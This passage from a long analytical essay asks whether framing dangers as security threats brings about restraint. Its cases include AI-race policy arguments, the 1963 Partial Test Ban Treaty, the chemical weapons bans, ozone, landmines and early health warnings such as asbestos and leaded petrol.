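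In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate risks a regular part of the UN Security Council's work on preventing conflict. More than 110 countries sponsored it, and twelve of the council's fifteen members voted for it. Russia vetoed it, India also voted against it, and China abstained. India argued that climate policy belonged in the UN climate treaty, under which rich countries had yet to keep their promises. Hakala and Kononenko (2022), in *Re-securitizing climate*, write that supporters of the security framing had hoped governments would recognize a shared threat and deal with it together under UN leadership. Hakala and Kononenko expected the war in Ukraine to make collective solutions even harder to reach.

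The dispute supports part of Wæver's argument, because labelling climate change a security issue would also have changed who was in charge of it, and many of the objections were about that. It is weaker evidence about restraint, since the resolution would not have limited anyone's emissions and the climate negotiations carried on without it. Most governments had supported the security framing, including those of small islands that might disappear, and Russia, a large exporter of oil and gas, had its own reasons to oppose action on climate.

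### Fear of a rival in AI policy

Critics of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* make the same argument about AI. By one count, the essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and the critics say this framing helps bring about the race it describes. If very capable AI requires enormous public spending, as Aschenbrenner expected, governments may pay for it only because someone has persuaded them that national survival depends on it. Without that belief, they might build it later or find it easier to agree on a pause.

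The critics also doubt his plan to build up a lead and then use part of it for safety. Security establishments often believe they are racing when they are not. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had ended, and in the late 1950s many American officials feared a "missile gap" when their country was ahead. A government that had justified its programme as a matter of survival would find it hard to announce that it could now safely slow down. And if China believed superintelligence would defeat its nuclear deterrent, it might attack before the Americans had finished.

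Supporters of Aschenbrenner can reply that a rival may race however Americans describe the technology, and that his critics have not shown that cooperation is feasible. The failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 gives that reply some weight. But Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to accept a limit while only the United States had the bomb. An agreement made before anyone has superintelligence would not have to preserve one side's monopoly, which favours the critics.

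In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri examines how the same fear becomes a reason to drop safeguards. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the reasoning that a country must remove safety rules so that its companies can move faster than its rival's. When each country reasons this way, all of them end up less safe. For example, in 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law.

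Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation for speed makes sense only if a faster country can keep its lead, if rules greatly slow innovation and if winning makes the country safer on balance. He rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Weak rules leave a country open to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons later, and eventually to systems that nobody can control.

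Abiri's evidence on how long a lead lasts is the most open to doubt. The figures compare systems that outsiders could test, and Aschenbrenner wanted the government to guard the best systems far more closely, which might make a lead last longer. Abiri also accepts that AI raises serious security problems, and argues for dealing with them through regulation. A government could therefore adopt his conclusions within a national security framing, provided it counted the dangers of its own technology as well as those from its rival.

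Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, find similar reasoning in military AI, where developers cite an arms race to justify weaker safety standards. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had helped build the atomic bomb and thought Truman was right to use it. During the Cold War, Starr proposed that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to the public than the ordinary risks of living, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. His example shows that rivalry does not have to lower safety standards, although his proposal concerned power stations, which gave the Soviet Union no military reason to cheat.

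### Fear of the technology

Most of these objections concern national security framing. Deudney's "us" and "them", the secrecy of 1944 and the Regulation Sacrifice all depend on an enemy, and humanity security framing does not require one. The people who tried hardest to control atomic energy were mostly those who feared the bomb, while those who refused to share information usually did so because they feared the Soviet Union.

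Some of the criticism, including Hobson and Corry's, applies to framing based on the security of humanity as much as to framing based on national security. Khlaaf and Myers West likewise object to talk of "existential" risk from AI because they think it lets technologists decide how much danger the public should accept, when in a democracy that decision belongs to elected governments and regulators.

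The two framings are also hard to separate in practice. Advocates who warn a government that a technology could destroy humankind also have to convince it that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, which may make the government want it first. Bohr told Churchill and Roosevelt how much the bomb would change the world, and they agreed about its power but kept it secret. Aschenbrenner took the loss of control over AI seriously and still concluded that the United States had to lead. A warning about the danger to humanity is therefore safer if it comes with a limit that rivals can verify, because a frightened government will otherwise turn to defenses it already knows how to build.

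## Were the test ban and the chemical weapons ban won on security arguments?

In the 1950s the American, Soviet and British governments regarded nuclear weapons as essential to their defence, while many people feared that fallout from testing them would give children cancer. Unlike the ozone case, the test ban therefore involved both national security and public health. Most histories treat the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as arms control, but its preamble also includes the aim of ending radioactive contamination. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 grew out of a much older belief that gas is a dishonourable way to kill. For both treaties, the argument that people first made for a ban may differ from the one that shaped the terms or the one that persuaded the US Senate.

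### Fallout becomes a public issue

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test named Castle Bravo. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive fallout contaminated hundreds of people, including Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew members of a Japanese tuna boat, one of whom died that September.

Higuchi's *Political Fallout* describes how Japanese authorities, with support from the American government and the tuna industry, tried to calm the public by checking catches against the strictest standards available. They found many more contaminated fish, which caused a national panic, and housewives led a new movement against nuclear weapons. The same year, India made the first proposal for an agreement to end nuclear tests, according to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)*.

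Until then, Higuchi finds, all three nuclear powers had defined the danger to the public as little more than acute illness near the test sites, because they saw weapons development as an emergency. They also secretly tracked fallout around the world for military intelligence. Security framing helped keep people from learning about a danger to their health, which is a good example of the secrecy that critics say such framing encourages.

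In June 1956 scientific committees in the United States and Britain published their first assessments of the health risks. Both were fairly reassuring about genetic damage, but they disagreed strongly about the cancer risk from strontium-90, a radioactive substance that resembles calcium and so passes through milk into children's bones. Supporters of arms control argued that governments should stop testing as a precaution while the question was open. Their opponents borrowed the language of pollution and promised a "clean bomb" that would produce little fallout.

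Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, took up the issue that year. More than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries then signed a petition against testing organized by the chemist Linus Pauling (Békés 2018, *The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The three governments stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated. Higuchi thinks the new understanding of fallout influenced this decision, but it did not make the governments cautious in the months before. *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table based largely on Swedish defence research, lists 116 explosions in 1958, more than twice as many as in 1957.

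During the moratorium, people began to measure fallout for themselves. In 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis started the Baby Tooth Survey, which asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth to be tested for strontium-90. It eventually collected more than 320,000. Békés reports that the survey found a hundredfold rise in strontium-90 between children born in 1945 and those born in 1965. That comparison came too late to influence the treaty, but the survey published its first results in 1961. In Minnesota and Wales, residents and local scientists tested food and drink, and officials had to admit that their assurances had little scientific basis after unusually contaminated wheat and milk were found.

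In April 1960, while running for president, Kennedy called radiation "poison" in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Wisconsin Association of Student Councils*. He said that nuclear tests so far posed no serious threat to the existence of mankind, but argued that no dose of radiation was harmless to everyone and that a few more children with cancer mattered even if statistics could not detect them. He therefore framed the danger of past tests as a matter of health rather than survival, although he added that a long new round of testing could threaten human existence. If the United States had to test again, he wanted it to do so mainly underground or in outer space.

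### Why the agreement came in 1963

The Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere on 1 September 1961. Two days later Kennedy and Macmillan (1961), in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*, offered to end tests that produced fallout. Their stated aims were to protect mankind from atmospheric pollution and to reduce international tensions. The opening of the earlier draft in the State Department's *Circular Telegram 386 to Certain Diplomatic Posts, September 2* mentioned only pollution.

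The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was also thinking about publicity. In *Letter from Amb. Caccia to President Kennedy, September 5*, he asked Kennedy whether they could make any statements to "help to hold world opinion in our favour". In a reply summarized in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, he judged that only a small minority objected to testing because they opposed nuclear weapons, while many more felt a "legitimate anxiety" about their health. The health wording was therefore partly tactical, but it made sense only because voters cared about fallout.

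Khrushchev refused the offer. The United States resumed underground tests that month and atmospheric tests the following April. Public protest grew. About 50,000 women marched in more than 60 American cities in November 1961, and in 1962 Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known writer on child care, said in a newspaper advertisement that he was worried about the effect of tests on children. Yet there were 178 explosions worldwide in 1962, more than in any other year, and 117 of them were in the atmosphere. Fear of fallout alone did not stop either side from testing while each thought the other was gaining from its tests.

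In August 1962 the United States and Britain said they wanted to end all nuclear testing. *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy and Macmillan, 1962) described this goal as serving every nation's interests. As a lesser step, the two governments offered a treaty without inspections that would ban all but underground tests, as NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear Tests* reported. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, but a year later all three governments signed a similar treaty.

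The Cuban missile crisis followed in October and frightened both governments. Békés thinks it brought their positions closer. They still could not agree on a ban covering underground tests, because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a partial ban. His quarrel with China, which opposed the treaty, had also given him a reason to improve relations with the West. Negotiators in Moscow then reached agreement in twelve days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

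American opinion explains this timing poorly. Békés cites polls in which 64 per cent of Americans supported a test ban in 1957 and 61 per cent in 1963. Soviet policy changed much more, most likely because of the fear of war. But fear of war alone would not have led anyone to a treaty that let both sides keep developing bombs underground. The partial ban was worth having on its own mainly because it would stop most of the fallout. Concern about health was probably necessary for this agreement, and perhaps the alarm over Cuba was too.

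### An arms control treaty with two purposes

Higuchi argues that a proposal for arms control became a "dual-purpose initiative", meant to restrain both the arms race and radioactive pollution. Scientists, officials and citizens in many countries argued over how dangerous fallout was and how much risk was acceptable, and in doing so tied the problem to the test ban. Holloway, Dorsey and colleagues (2024), in *Roundtable on Toshihiro Higuchi*, introduce the book as presenting the treaty in a wholly new light.

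According to Békés, politicians mostly wanted a test ban to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and stabilize relations between the superpowers, while scientists and citizens wanted one to stop the radiation. Higuchi accepts that policymakers still saw testing as a matter of national security, but finds that some political leaders and scientific advisers also thought fallout morally objectionable.

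The treaty's wording, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, supports the view that the treaty had two purposes. In the preamble, the parties name general disarmament as their principal aim, but also state their wish "to put an end to the contamination of mans environment by radioactive substances". Article I prohibits even underground tests if they spread radioactive debris beyond the territory of the state that carries them out.

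Concern for health would explain this choice of limits, because an explosion sealed deep in rock releases little fallout. The need for verification would explain it too. Kennedy told Americans that only underground tests required on-site inspectors, and that the treaty banned just those tests "that we ourselves can police". The debris rule fits both explanations, since radioactive dust that crosses a border can harm people there and also lets their government detect the test.

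The difficulty of verification does not fully explain why the 1963 treaty set no limit on the size of underground tests. Earthquake sensors could already identify the biggest explosions from abroad, and in 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed banning underground tests above a set seismic magnitude. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a limit until 1974. A concern limited to fallout would explain the omission, and so would the military's wish to keep testing.

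The ban on tests in outer space fits neither explanation well. In 1960 Kennedy listed space as a place where tests would add little to fallout, and in 1963 he admitted that explosions many millions of miles away might go undetected. But he said the United States could build a system to detect them and that a cheater would gain little. The wish to restrain the arms race, or simply to leave no obvious gap in the ban, seems to have mattered more.

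Higuchi adds that American opponents of arms control developed underground testing during the moratorium to contain fallout without stopping tests altogether. Soviet scientists later worked out similar methods. The health argument had made atmospheric testing unacceptable, and underground testing met that objection. In the inequality *B* > *C* + *pL*, it lowered *C*, the cost of giving up atmospheric tests, much as substitutes did for CFCs.

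### Kennedy's address and the Senate

On 26 July 1963 Kennedy, in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, set out four gains.

| Gain, in Kennedy's order | His reasoning | Type of framing |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tension | A nuclear war could kill more than 300 million people in under an hour, and an agreement might lead away from it | Humanity security |
| Less fallout | Tests pollute everyone's air without their consent, and the loss of even one life should concern us all | Health and environment |
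| Fewer nuclear powers | More owners would raise the chance of accidental war | Mostly humanity security |
| A safer arms race | A nation is not always safer with more arms if its adversary is adding to its own | National security |

Security took up most of Kennedy's speech on the test ban treaty, and he often framed it as a matter of survival. He said that both sides could destroy the human race several times over and spoke of a slide toward "final annihilation". But he conceded that the treaty would not reduce stockpiles, halt the production of weapons or end the threat of nuclear war. The ban would directly reduce fallout, while the other gains depended on what governments did next.

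The speech only partly meets the narrow definition of security framing. Kennedy described a threat to survival but asked for no exceptional measures, and he welcomed a debate in the country and the Senate. He weighed the small risk of Soviet cheating against the larger risks of unlimited testing, which is how governments ordinarily judge a policy. The last gain he listed counts against the view that national security framing always works against restraint, because he named the Soviet Union as an adversary and used the rivalry as a reason to accept a limit.

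The Kennedy Library's catalogue entry, *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, lists the strengthening of national security first, although Kennedy put it last in the broadcast. His *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* of 8 August had a different emphasis, beginning with the effort to limit the arms race. In extracts that Time printed the following week, he claimed only that the treaty would "inhibit" that race, not "prohibit" it.

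Doubtful senators mostly wanted to know whether the treaty would weaken the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, expressed concerns on 12 August but supported ratification, according to the State Department's *August 1963*. They asked for safeguards, including a vigorous programme of underground tests and readiness to resume atmospheric ones. Kennedy promised these in his September *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, which the Senate's two party leaders had suggested he write to them. In it, he called the treaty safe as well as necessary.

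Some senators also worried that the treaty might restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. In the debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, assured them that it was "not a ban-the-bomb treaty". The Senate consented to ratification on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

Outside the Senate, the campaign still relied heavily on health arguments. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found a leading anti-testing group, worked with the White House to organize a citizens' committee for the treaty. Public concern gave senators a reason to vote for it, but the doubtful votes depended on the security promises, which removed an objection. Security arguments therefore did more than health arguments to win ratification. However, the promises were about keeping American military power and had little to do with the survival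 of humankind.

### Testing after 1963

The figures below combine the Swedish-based table with the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* for the years after 2006. They leave out the two bombs dropped on Japan.

| Explosions | 1945–1963 | 1964–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere or under water | 459 | 69 |
| Underground | 141 | 1,387 |
| Total | 600 | 1,456 |

France and China, which had refused to sign the treaty, carried out all 69 of the later atmospheric tests. The treaty stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from polluting the air with tests, but it did little to limit weapons development. The United States alone exploded 683 more devices underground, over five times as many as it had by the end of 1963.

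The test ban comes closer to a precautionary success when judged as an environmental measure. Governments agreed to it while scientists still disagreed about the risk, and it greatly reduced a source of contamination. But some of the harm had already happened. One estimate cited by Békés, from two groups critical of nuclear weapons, puts deaths from atmospheric test fallout at 430,000 by 2000.

Countries outside the treaty also faced public disapproval. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout in the Pacific, and France moved its tests underground after 1974. China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. Higuchi notes that no country which has since declared itself a nuclear power has tested in the atmosphere.

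Underground testing still did harm. A fully contained explosion leaves most of its radioactivity in the rock, but some tests vented to the surface. M. V. Ramana, a disarmament specialist, says in IPS's *Any Resumption of US Tests May Trigger Threats from Other Nuclear Powers* that more than half of the tests in Nevada released some radioactivity into the air. In 1999 scientists found plutonium 1.3 kilometres from the site of a 1968 test there. Higuchi argues that governments hid this harm from the public by moving tests underground. People who lived near the old test sites also got little attention.

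The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatories but has not come into force because it lacks nine required ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. American officials have accused China and Russia of secret low-yield tests, which both countries deny. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations and that no state is openly violating the ban.

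A senior State Department official told senators in March 2026 that full-scale underground tests remained possible but that the administration had not discussed atmospheric ones, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. This is slight evidence that the rule against atmospheric tests, which was based on contamination, has lasted better than the wider rule against testing. But atmospheric tests also offer few military advantages over underground ones, so the difference may partly reflect how little states give up by forgoing them. When the Chinese, Russian and American leaders met that November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint declaration does not mention testing (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

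### The moral rule against gas

Governments first restricted gas as a weapon sixteen years before anyone used it on a large scale. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, they promised not to use projectiles designed solely to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The United States refused to join. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles, and both sides soon fired gas shells as well. During the First World War, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured more than a million.

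The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons in war, so countries could still make and keep them. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate with them. The US Army's chemical service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry campaigned against the protocol, and the US Senate did not consent to it until 1974.

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, but the main European armies, despite having large stocks, did not use it against one another in the Second World War. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price doubted that they held back because gas was too ineffective or too cruel. Gas masks and changes in the wind limit its value, but armies have kept other weapons with serious drawbacks. People also called firearms and submarines barbarous when they were new, then came to accept them.

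Price traced the difference to history. Delegates in 1899 could agree easily because they were banning a weapon that hardly existed, but their promise gave later critics a rule to cite. Gas was also easy to associate with poison, which many people had long considered treacherous. After the First World War, even supporters of gas added to its reputation by exaggerating its power in order to win money and protection for the chemical industry. Avoiding gas became a mark of a civilized nation. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt said that gas had been "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind".

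Fear of retaliation is the obvious alternative explanation. Price replied that the same fear did not stop either side from bombing cities. American conduct in the Pacific is better evidence for him. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate, and gas might have worked against soldiers in caves, yet the United States did not use it. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro argued instead that most armies disliked gas because it did not suit the way they expected to fight, so they had not prepared well enough to use it.

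These explanations can all be partly right. A moral rule may have discouraged armies from preparing for gas warfare, and poor preparation would then have made gas less attractive. The rule is hard to classify as either a security or a health argument, because it condemned gas as a shameful way to fight, whether or not gas threatened anyone's survival. The rule also covered only the use of gas, and governments that disapproved of gas went on making it for decades.

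### Dugway and the limits at home

On 13 March 1968 an air force jet sprayed the nerve agent VX over Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah. Over the next few days about 6,000 sheep fell ill or died in and around Skull Valley, some more than 25 miles away. The army paid the ranchers but did not accept responsibility.

The accident showed that a weapon meant for foreign enemies could kill animals, and perhaps people, on American farms. In 1969 the public learned that the army planned to send old chemical weapons across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic. Representative Richard McCarthy of New York pressed for hearings. That July a leak of nerve agent on the Japanese island of Okinawa exposed more than twenty Americans and revealed that the United States kept chemical weapons there.

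Congress responded with a law that Nixon signed on 19 November 1969, six days before he announced his decision on biological weapons. It restricted open-air tests of lethal agents and their transport within the United States. The defence secretary had to find that each test or shipment was necessary for national security, and the country's senior public health officials had to review the danger to people nearby. Later laws required the army to make agents harmless before disposing of them and ended dumping at sea.

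As with the test ban, the health argument led to limits on the activities that endangered bystanders but left the weapons in place. Nixon stopped the production of new chemical weapons but kept the existing stock for retaliation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to replace that stock with binary weapons, in which two less dangerous chemicals mix to form a nerve agent only after firing. Supporters pointed out that these would be safer to store and transport. They could thus use the health argument to promote a new weapon, as others had with the "clean bomb". Congress resisted for several years before allowing production.

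### Iraq and the 1993 convention

When governments agreed the biological weapons treaty, they promised to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, but the talks in Geneva moved slowly. The talks became more urgent when Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran during their war of 1980–88, which United Nations investigators confirmed from 1984 on. In March 1988 Iraq also killed several thousand Kurds in a chemical attack on the town of Halabja. It had bought much of its equipment and many of its chemicals from Western companies.

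In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty banning chemical weapons, which would have let inspectors visit suspected sites at short notice. The next year Australia brought together a group of countries to control exports of chemicals used to make the weapons. Western officials had begun to worry that many more states would acquire chemical weapons, which some called the poor man's atomic bomb, and the prospect of facing gas in the 1991 Gulf War made the danger to Western troops immediate. In May 1991 Bush, by then president, promised that the United States would give up the use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once a treaty was in force.

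The case for banning chemical weapons was largely a national security argument. American forces could defeat likely enemies without gas, so they had more to gain from denying it to others than from keeping it. The end of the Cold War also removed an obstacle to a ban, because the Soviet Union had become willing to accept foreign inspectors. The moral rule against gas mattered too. Governments could propose to abolish gas, while few would have considered abolishing artillery, which kills far more soldiers.

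The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. It bans the weapons and requires countries to destroy their stocks. Because many ordinary chemicals can be used to make weapons, inspectors regularly visit commercial plants. A member can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member country. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, much as the Montreal Protocol did. Most of these rules were shaped by concerns about verification and commerce, and the rules on destruction by concerns about health and the environment. Countries may not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits.

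### The Senate debate of 1997

The convention was due to come into force on 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States ratified it. Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. He and his allies argued that Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea had not signed, that inspectors could not catch small secret programmes, and that foreign inspections might expose business secrets or violate the constitutional limits on searches. Several former defence secretaries agreed, and also feared that the provisions on chemical trade would help hostile countries obtain the technology.

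President Bill Clinton's supporters answered with security arguments of their own. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, and Colin Powell, the most senior American military officer during that war, both favoured the treaty. Supporters said that it would make gas harder for enemies to obtain and would help intelligence agencies to find secret programmes. They also cited the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, in which a religious cult killed 13 people. The chemical industry, which had opposed the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, now backed the ban and estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out.

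A 1985 law already required the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons stock, so the Senate was mainly deciding whether to hold other countries to a similar rule, rather than whether to give up a valued weapon. In the inequality, *C* was therefore low, and the two sides argued about *p* and *L*. After agreeing to 28 conditions, the Senate consented to ratification on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, voted for the treaty after Clinton promised in writing to withdraw if other countries used its trade provisions to spread chemical weapons.

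National security arguments therefore contributed most to ratification, with some help from commercial arguments. Opponents also relied mainly on national security, so senators could regard gas as a security threat and still vote either way. It seems to have mattered more that respected military figures thought the country would be safer with the treaty, and that the United States had already decided to do without the weapons.

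### Destroying the stocks

Health became a central concern again when the army had to get rid of the weapons. The 1985 law required maximum protection for workers, the public and the environment. The army planned to burn the chemicals in special incinerators, but many people who lived nearby feared toxic smoke. Because Congress had restricted the movement of the weapons, the army had to destroy them at all eight of its storage sites on the American mainland and on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific.

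Residents near the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky organized a national campaign for alternatives to burning the weapons. In 1996 Congress ordered the army to study other methods, and the plants in Kentucky and Colorado eventually neutralized most of their agent with chemicals. The campaigners wanted the weapons gone as much as the treaty's supporters did, but their objections contributed to the delay, along with technical problems and rising costs. The United States missed the treaty's extended deadline of April 2012 by more than eleven years.

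The United States destroyed its last chemical weapon in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, then confirmed that its members had eliminated all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. This confirmation did not cover undeclared weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine.

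## Whether framing causes action: what history and experiments can show

Supporters of the test ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention made several arguments at once, so it is hard to tell from either treaty how much any one of them mattered. A larger set of cases can help if it includes warnings that failed. Researchers can also run experiments in which they give different people different arguments and compare how they react.

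One case of restraint without security framing would show that such framing is not strictly necessary, but it would not show that other framings work as often. Suppose campaigners warned of 100 dangers on health grounds and governments limited five, while others warned of 20 dangers on security grounds and governments limited eight. Security framing would not be necessary, but governments would have limited 40 per cent of the dangers presented as security threats and only 5 per cent of those presented as health threats. Someone who studied only the five health successes would not see this difference.

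Studies of securitization have a similar fault. In *Failed Securitization*, Ruzicka (2019) found that scholars had written almost entirely about cases in which an audience accepted the security claim. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had encouraged this because they thought successful cases revealed what security currently means. Ruzicka objects that a cause that seems to explain the successes may also have been present in the failures. He adds that most securitizing moves may fail, but nobody has collected the data needed to tell. So even P(*R* | *S*), the rate of restraint with a security framing, is unknown.

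### Sears's ten cases

Sears's dissertation partly avoids this fault because it includes failures. On one reading, four of its ten cases were full or partial successes: ozone, biological weapons, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from a nuclear war would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The other six are atomic energy control, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, the loss of species, and AI.

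Several of these labels are open to dispute. Belfield doubts that biological weapons belong among the successes, given the Soviet programme. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find no successful attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with two of the four. The outcome for AI is not yet known.

For the claim of necessity, the label on ozone matters most.

| | Ozone as a humanity security case | Ozone as an environmental case |
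|---|---|---|
| Successes with a humanity security framing | 4 of 10 (40%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Successes without one | No cases | 1 of 1 |
| Is the framing always necessary? | Nothing in the set refutes it | Ozone refutes it |

Moving ozone from one column to the other barely changes the success rate for security framing, but it reverses the conclusion about whether such framing is necessary. The "1 of 1" is not a reliable success rate either, since people study ozone because the treaty worked. With ozone in the left-hand column, the cases could not have refuted the claim that security framing is necessary, because Sears chose dangers that someone had already presented as threats to humanity. Judging whether the framing helped would also require knowing how often efforts succeed without it.

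The ten cases are better suited to Sears's narrower claim that, among such dangers, the great powers act when the humanity framing prevails over the national one. But framing might accompany restraint without producing it, because good relations between the great powers could make leaders readier both to speak of humanity and to sign treaties. In the abstract of his dissertation, reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears names consensus or rivalry among the great powers as the central dynamic. The test ban of 1963 and the biological weapons treaty of 1972 both came when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving.

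### The charge of circularity

Sears counts an inadequate response by governments as part of macrosecuritization failure, so some critics think his theory is true by definition. The claim that such failure leaves humankind in danger is indeed true by definition.

But the theory also proposes a cause, the victory of the national framing, and historians can look for evidence of that in records from before the decision. Similarly, doctors say a treatment has failed when the patient doesn't recover, and they can still discover that too small a dose caused the failure.

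A more serious problem is that the definition combines two questions that can have different answers, whether governments accepted the framing and whether they did enough. Some parliaments have accepted the framing by declaring a climate emergency but kept their ordinary climate policies. With ozone, governments did enough without accepting that human survival was at stake. If success and failure are the only categories, a researcher can easily record the ozone treaty, which was plainly not a failure, as a success for a framing that the people in charge did not use.

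### Whether ozone was securitized

Several people did speak of the environment in security terms at the time. Hough recounts that George Kennan, the diplomat who had shaped American policy towards the Soviet Union, wrote in 1985 of "two unprecedented and supreme dangers", nuclear war and the damage that industry and population growth were doing to natural resources. Mathews's 1989 article named ozone depletion among the problems that should become matters of state security, because she thought they caused regional instability. She would have had little reason to ask for this if governments had already been treating ozone that way.

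Scientists also used the language of threat. *Second Only to Nuclear War* (Allan 2017) argues that in the disputes over ozone and nuclear winter, researchers learned to present damage to the atmosphere as a danger to human existence. They later used the same themes for climate change. This partly supports Sears's classification, because some speakers did claim such a danger, but the audience also has to accept the claim.

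The answer depends on the definition of securitization. Ozone does not qualify under the original theory, because American officials kept to the Clean Air Act and the ordinary treaty process. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde themselves concluded that most environmental problems stay in normal politics because the harm is too far off to cause panic.

Floyd's test is easier to pass because it does not require rule-breaking, and a generous reader could say that the Reagan administration passed it. But in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture also made bacon producers use less nitrite, a preservative that can form cancer-causing compounds. If declaring a danger to health is enough, that rule counts as securitization too, and hardly any cases of restraint are left that could test whether securitization is necessary.

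Under the narrow definition of security framing, ozone was an environmental and health case, so it shows that security framing is not strictly necessary for restraint. Recombinant DNA is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

Those who think security framing is necessary for restraint can still limit the claim to weapons. Defence ministries take part in every decision about weapons, so security always comes up, and its mention alone is little evidence that the framing was necessary. A better test is whether governments have banned a weapon mainly on other grounds. In 1995 they agreed a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used such weapons on any scale. The Red Cross had led the campaign, arguing that deliberate blinding was needlessly cruel, not that lasers threatened anyone's survival.

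Two years later more than 120 countries signed a treaty against anti-personnel landmines, after a campaign about the farmers and children whom mines kill and maim long after a war ends. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Humanitarian arguments were therefore enough to limit a widely used weapon until some governments came to think they needed it for defence. These cases count against the claim that restraint requires security framing, even for weapons, although armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers and mines did. They do not show that humanitarian arguments could remove a weapon that a great power believes it needs to survive.

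### Health warnings that failed for decades

Restraint without a security framing is possible, but it can come very late. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examined fourteen hazards, from radiation to CFCs, to see whether governments could have acted sooner on what people knew. One cause of delay it identified is that the costs of prevention are usually visible, fall on identifiable people and come soon, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and later.

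Asbestos is the starkest example. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. A French inspector reported about 50 deaths among female textile workers in 1906. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British government study then found that 66 per cent of those employed for 20 years or more had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Britain introduced rules on dust in 1931, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them between then and 1968.

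Leaded petrol followed a similar course in the United States. Oil companies began selling it in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. After five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery in October 1924, New York City and some other places temporarily banned sales. At a government conference in May 1925, public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison city dwellers. A federal committee found no good reason to prohibit the fuel and recommended more research. Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry, dominated that research for the next four decades.

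| Hazard | Early warning | First limits | Stronger controls | Ban or phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
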